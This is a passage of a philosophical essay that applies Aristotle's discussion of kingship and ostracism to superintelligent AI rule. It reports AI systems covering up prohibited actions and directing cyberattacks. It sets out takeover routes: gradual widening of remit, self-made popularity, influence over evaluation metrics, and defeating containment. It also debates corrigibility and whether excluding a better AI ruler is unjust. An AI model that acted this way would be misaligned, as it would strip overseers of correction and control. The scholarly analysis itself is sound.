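Suppose, for illustration, that 99 in 100 of the system's proposals are good, and that the assembly blocks 30 percent of the bad ones and 5 percent of the good ones. A veto would then do more good than harm if a bad proposal would do more than 16.5 times as much harm as a good one would do good. That could easily be true of a decision about war, but probably isn't true of most decisions about drains. On these figures, the people should keep control of major decisions and leave minor ones to the system. This reverses the arrangement under Riesbeck's king, who makes the most general decisions and leaves lesser offices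 to his subjects.

If the system were right 999 times in 1,000, the harm would have to be 166.5 times the benefit. If the assembly could no longer recognise any bad proposals, *c* would be zero and the veto would be useless. Rost expects something like this when the gap in ability becomes very large. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that diverse groups outperform individual experts, but Rost points out that her argument assumes the expert and the group have the same kind of mind. So a sufficiently superior system might meet Riesbeck's standard, but people who could no longer spot its mistakes would also be unable to tell whether it had.

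### Superiority that the ruled can see

In VII.14, the superiority of Aristotle's permanent rulers is indisputable and plain to their subjects. An AI system can demonstrate its ability by solving problems that people cannot, but its values are much harder to demonstrate.

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, have been trying to make those values visible. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work and now concentrates on research that could improve safety within about 18 months. People have mostly monitored models by reading their answers and written reasoning, and Lindsey expects this to become less reliable as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better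 than earlier Claude models at solving problems silently.

Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Lindsey mentions that Claude and other systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and tried to cover up prohibited actions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that researchers poorly understand the limits of many monitoring techniques, and that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops.

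Aristotle's condition is awkward to apply to AI. In his account, a difference as great as that between gods and human beings would be obvious because of its size. Greater ability makes an AI system's intelligence more obvious but may make its motives harder to see.

Perhaps people could judge an AI ruler by its results. Aristotle thought the person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, and *Aristotle on AI* cites this to support human judgement of AI. Rost discusses a modern version from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in which an authority is legitimate if people who follow it do better at what they already have reason to do. They need not understand its reasoning, but they must be able to assess its record independently.

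Rost thinks a superintelligence would be difficult to judge, for three reasons. Its decisions would change so much that nobody could say how things would have gone without it. It could influence the measures people used to judge it. And it might be the only one able to tell whether those measures captured what people valued. People could miss harm it was doing, just as a householder who sees that the roof leaks may never discover that the pipes are slowly poisoning him.

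People may also believe they see a superiority that is not there. Uyar (2024), in *ASI as the New God*, observes that nobody double-checks a pocket calculator, and predicts that people will trust a superintelligence in the same way on moral questions. Uyar imagines a system that has ended several wars and then names a hundred people to kill for the good of future generations. Uyar offers no evidence about how people would respond, but the error is familiar. Aristotle wanted his godlike rulers to be visibly superior in body, though he knew that someone with a fine body can have a poor soul. Intelligence could mislead people in the same way, because they can see it and may infer goodness from it.

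### Willing obedience

A king ceases to be a king when his subjects no longer want him, so their willingness has to last, and they have to be able to withdraw it.

Rost describes three ways people might lose that ability without intending to. Legislatures could keep handing the system new subjects because it had handled the earlier ones well. In an emergency, it could exceed its mandate successfully and receive approval afterwards. And since problems overlap, a system that saw the connections between them would have a reason to widen its remit. Every step might be voluntary, yet people could end up with a ruler they could not dismiss.

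Even lasting approval would be hard to interpret, because a superintelligence would probably be very good at persuasion and might have created its own popularity. Sparrow uses Pettit's "eyeball test" of whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. People who depended on the goodwill of a far more powerful system would have a strong incentive to please it, as cats and dogs please their owners. To an observer, this prudent obedience would look much like the glad obedience that Aristotle describes.

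The obvious safeguard is to make the system corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown. Rost finds this paradoxical, since a corrigible superintelligence would accept limits that it could overcome. It might accept them because it had the right values, but that assumes that alignment has been solved. Its makers might find limits that hold however capable it is, but nobody has demonstrated such limits for a superintelligence. Or it might be too weak to escape, but then it would not be a superintelligence. Rost also leaves open the possibility that the system would decide for itself that keeping people's trust was part of governing well. Aristotle gives a precedent in Theopompus of Sparta, who gave up some of his power so that the kingship would last.

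Aristotle holds that a lawful king's guard should be weaker than the people as a whole, which suggests a similar limit for an AI ruler. Such a ruler could enforce the law but could never defeat everyone together. It would not be an absolute king in any full sense, because it would govern only as long as people let it. Requiring willing obedience therefore conflicts with the absolute power it is supposed to justify, at least when people cannot verify the ruler's character.

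### Containment as a form of ostracism

If a system does not meet these conditions, Aristotle's other option is removal. For AI, the nearest equivalent is containment, limiting a system's access and actions so that it cannot gain power, whatever its intentions. Containment has a good deal in common with ostracism, though neither Sparrow nor Rost makes the comparison.

The Athenians could ostracise a man without proving that he had done anything wrong, and an AI can be contained on the same basis. Supporters of containment need only show that a system could do great damage if it were wicked. The ten-year limit on exile, which made it a precaution rather than a punishment, is also worth copying. For AI, this would mean reviewing the restrictions as evidence about a system's values improved.

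Aristotle partly approves of ostracizing people for their wealth, friends or political strength, but not for surpassing virtue. His argument therefore supports containing an AI system because of its power, but it would no longer do so if the system's virtue ever became as plain as its intelligence.

Aristotle also complains that cities used ostracism for factional ends, as in the case of Hyperbolus. Similarly, a company could campaign for strict limits on its rivals' AI systems, and a government could contain every system except its own. Exiling a man removed his influence from Athens, but a contained system still works for whoever controls it, and the experiment by Del Pinal and colleagues suggests that the most obedient systems are the easiest to misuse. Containing the system may therefore leave the most dangerous concentration of power in place. Aristotle's grounds for ostracism would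 apply better to the system's owners than to the system itself.

The comparison also fails in some ways. Ostracism works on a man because he can be in only one place, but restricting one copy of an AI system leaves the others unrestricted. Copying also undermines the premise that the godlike individual has no equals, since a perfect copy would be an equal, and by Aristotle's rule equals should take turns ruling. But identical copies would make identical mistakes, so a council of them would be no harder to corrupt than one alone. Rost suggests that systems with different aims might check one another, which is closer to the mixed crowd that Aristotle defends in III.11.

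The most serious difference from ostracism is that removal may be impossible. No Athenian was stronger than all the others together, so the citizens could make any one man leave by voting. Sparrow reports that writers on superintelligence generally assume such a system could defeat human attempts to limit its power. The citizens would then be like the hares in the fable, making speeches to lions. Containment has to begin while people can still enforce it, probably before they know whether the system deserves it.

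### The lawgiver's duty

Aristotle thought a lawgiver should arrange the constitution from the start so that the city never needs ostracism. The equivalent for superintelligence is not to build one, which is what Sparrow recommends. If research carries a real risk of producing a superintelligence, people should reconsider whether to do it at all. Sparrow considers trying to make the system friendly a distraction, because a friendly superintelligence would still dominate people.

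The advice fits AI better than it fits the godlike man, whom a city devoted to virtue could hardly try to prevent. Somebody has to make a superintelligence, and nobody suffers an injustice by never being made. Not making one avoids the choice between exiling it and obeying it. Anyone who did make one would bear a responsibility that the godlike man's neighbours never had, because they would have created the problem that everyone else had to solve.

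The first of two main objections is practical. Aristotle's lawgiver had authority over one city, whereas every state and company capable of building a superintelligence would have to hold back, and no lawgiver has authority over all of them. Governments have prohibited chemical and biological weapons, so it is too hasty to conclude, as Sparrow notes many people do, that there is no point in trying because whatever can be invented will be. But those prohibitions do not require anyone to give up a benefit as large as the one that a good superintelligence might bring.

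The second objection is that excluding a superhuman intellect would mean giving up the benefits it could bring. Ober and Tasioulas offer a partial answer, which is that developers could aim for tools that extend human abilities rather than general-purpose systems that match them in every area. People would keep many of the gains without creating a rival for office. This distinction may not hold, because a tool that becomes good enough at many tasks starts to resemble a general-purpose system.

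### Would excluding a better ruler be unjust?

The case for AI rule is strongest for a system whose practical wisdom everyone acknowledges. Keeping it from power would resemble the treatment Aristotle rejects in III.13. In the translation given in *What To Do With an Exceptional Man?*, on the classics blog Sententiae Antiquae, nobody would think it right to "exile or disenfranchise" a man of surpassing virtue. The Greek is closer to "expel or remove", but the wider wording suits AI, since a contained system stays where it is and loses only its access to power.

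Aristotle's claim is partly about what others owe the man of surpassing virtue, and that part applies to AI only if an AI system can be wronged. Del Pinal and colleagues report that some researchers take seriously the possibility that AI systems will soon have moral status. If AI systems lack moral status, Aristotle's example of the flute still offers some support for letting them rule. A machine that played best would have a claim to the best flute because the music would be better, although giving the flute to someone else would not wrong the machine. The argument would then rest on what is good for the city rather than on what the ruler deserves.

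In that form the argument is hard to dismiss. If the system would prevent wars and famines that human governments would not, keeping it out of office would lead to deaths, many of them among people who had no part in the decision. Rost calls this appeal to results the strongest case for AI government. The usual answer, which Rost takes from the philosopher David Estlund, is that knowing more than other people does not make anyone their boss. Locke would have agreed, since he thought authority was never a reward for merit. This answer explains why the system has no right to rule, but not why people would be wise to refuse its rule if so many would die as a result.

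A better answer is that they could take its advice. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a program's estimate of whether an offender will commit another crime, provided they received warnings about the program's limits and did not let it determine the sentence. Rost uses this case to show that a program can advise without ruling while judges can still think for themselves, but doubts that a superintelligence would remain only an adviser. If people followed its advice every time because they could no longer evaluate it, it would in effect be their king, though they would keep the legal right to stop.

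Opponents of AI rule can argue, without assuming that the system is bad, that people who wrongly exclude a good system can admit it later, whereas people who wrongly give power to a bad one may never get it back. This supports waiting more than permanent exclusion, though waiting also harms people. Sparrow's objection goes further, because domination would remain even if everyone knew that the system was good. Yet Sparrow concedes that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become AI's pets, so even this objection might be outweighed.

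If an AI system's virtue were beyond dispute and nobody could govern as well, even with its help, Aristotle would probably say that refusing to obey it was unjust. Anyone who would still refuse has to reject his premise that office should go to whoever can use it best. That premise also supports his case for aristocracy and part of his defence of rule by the many.
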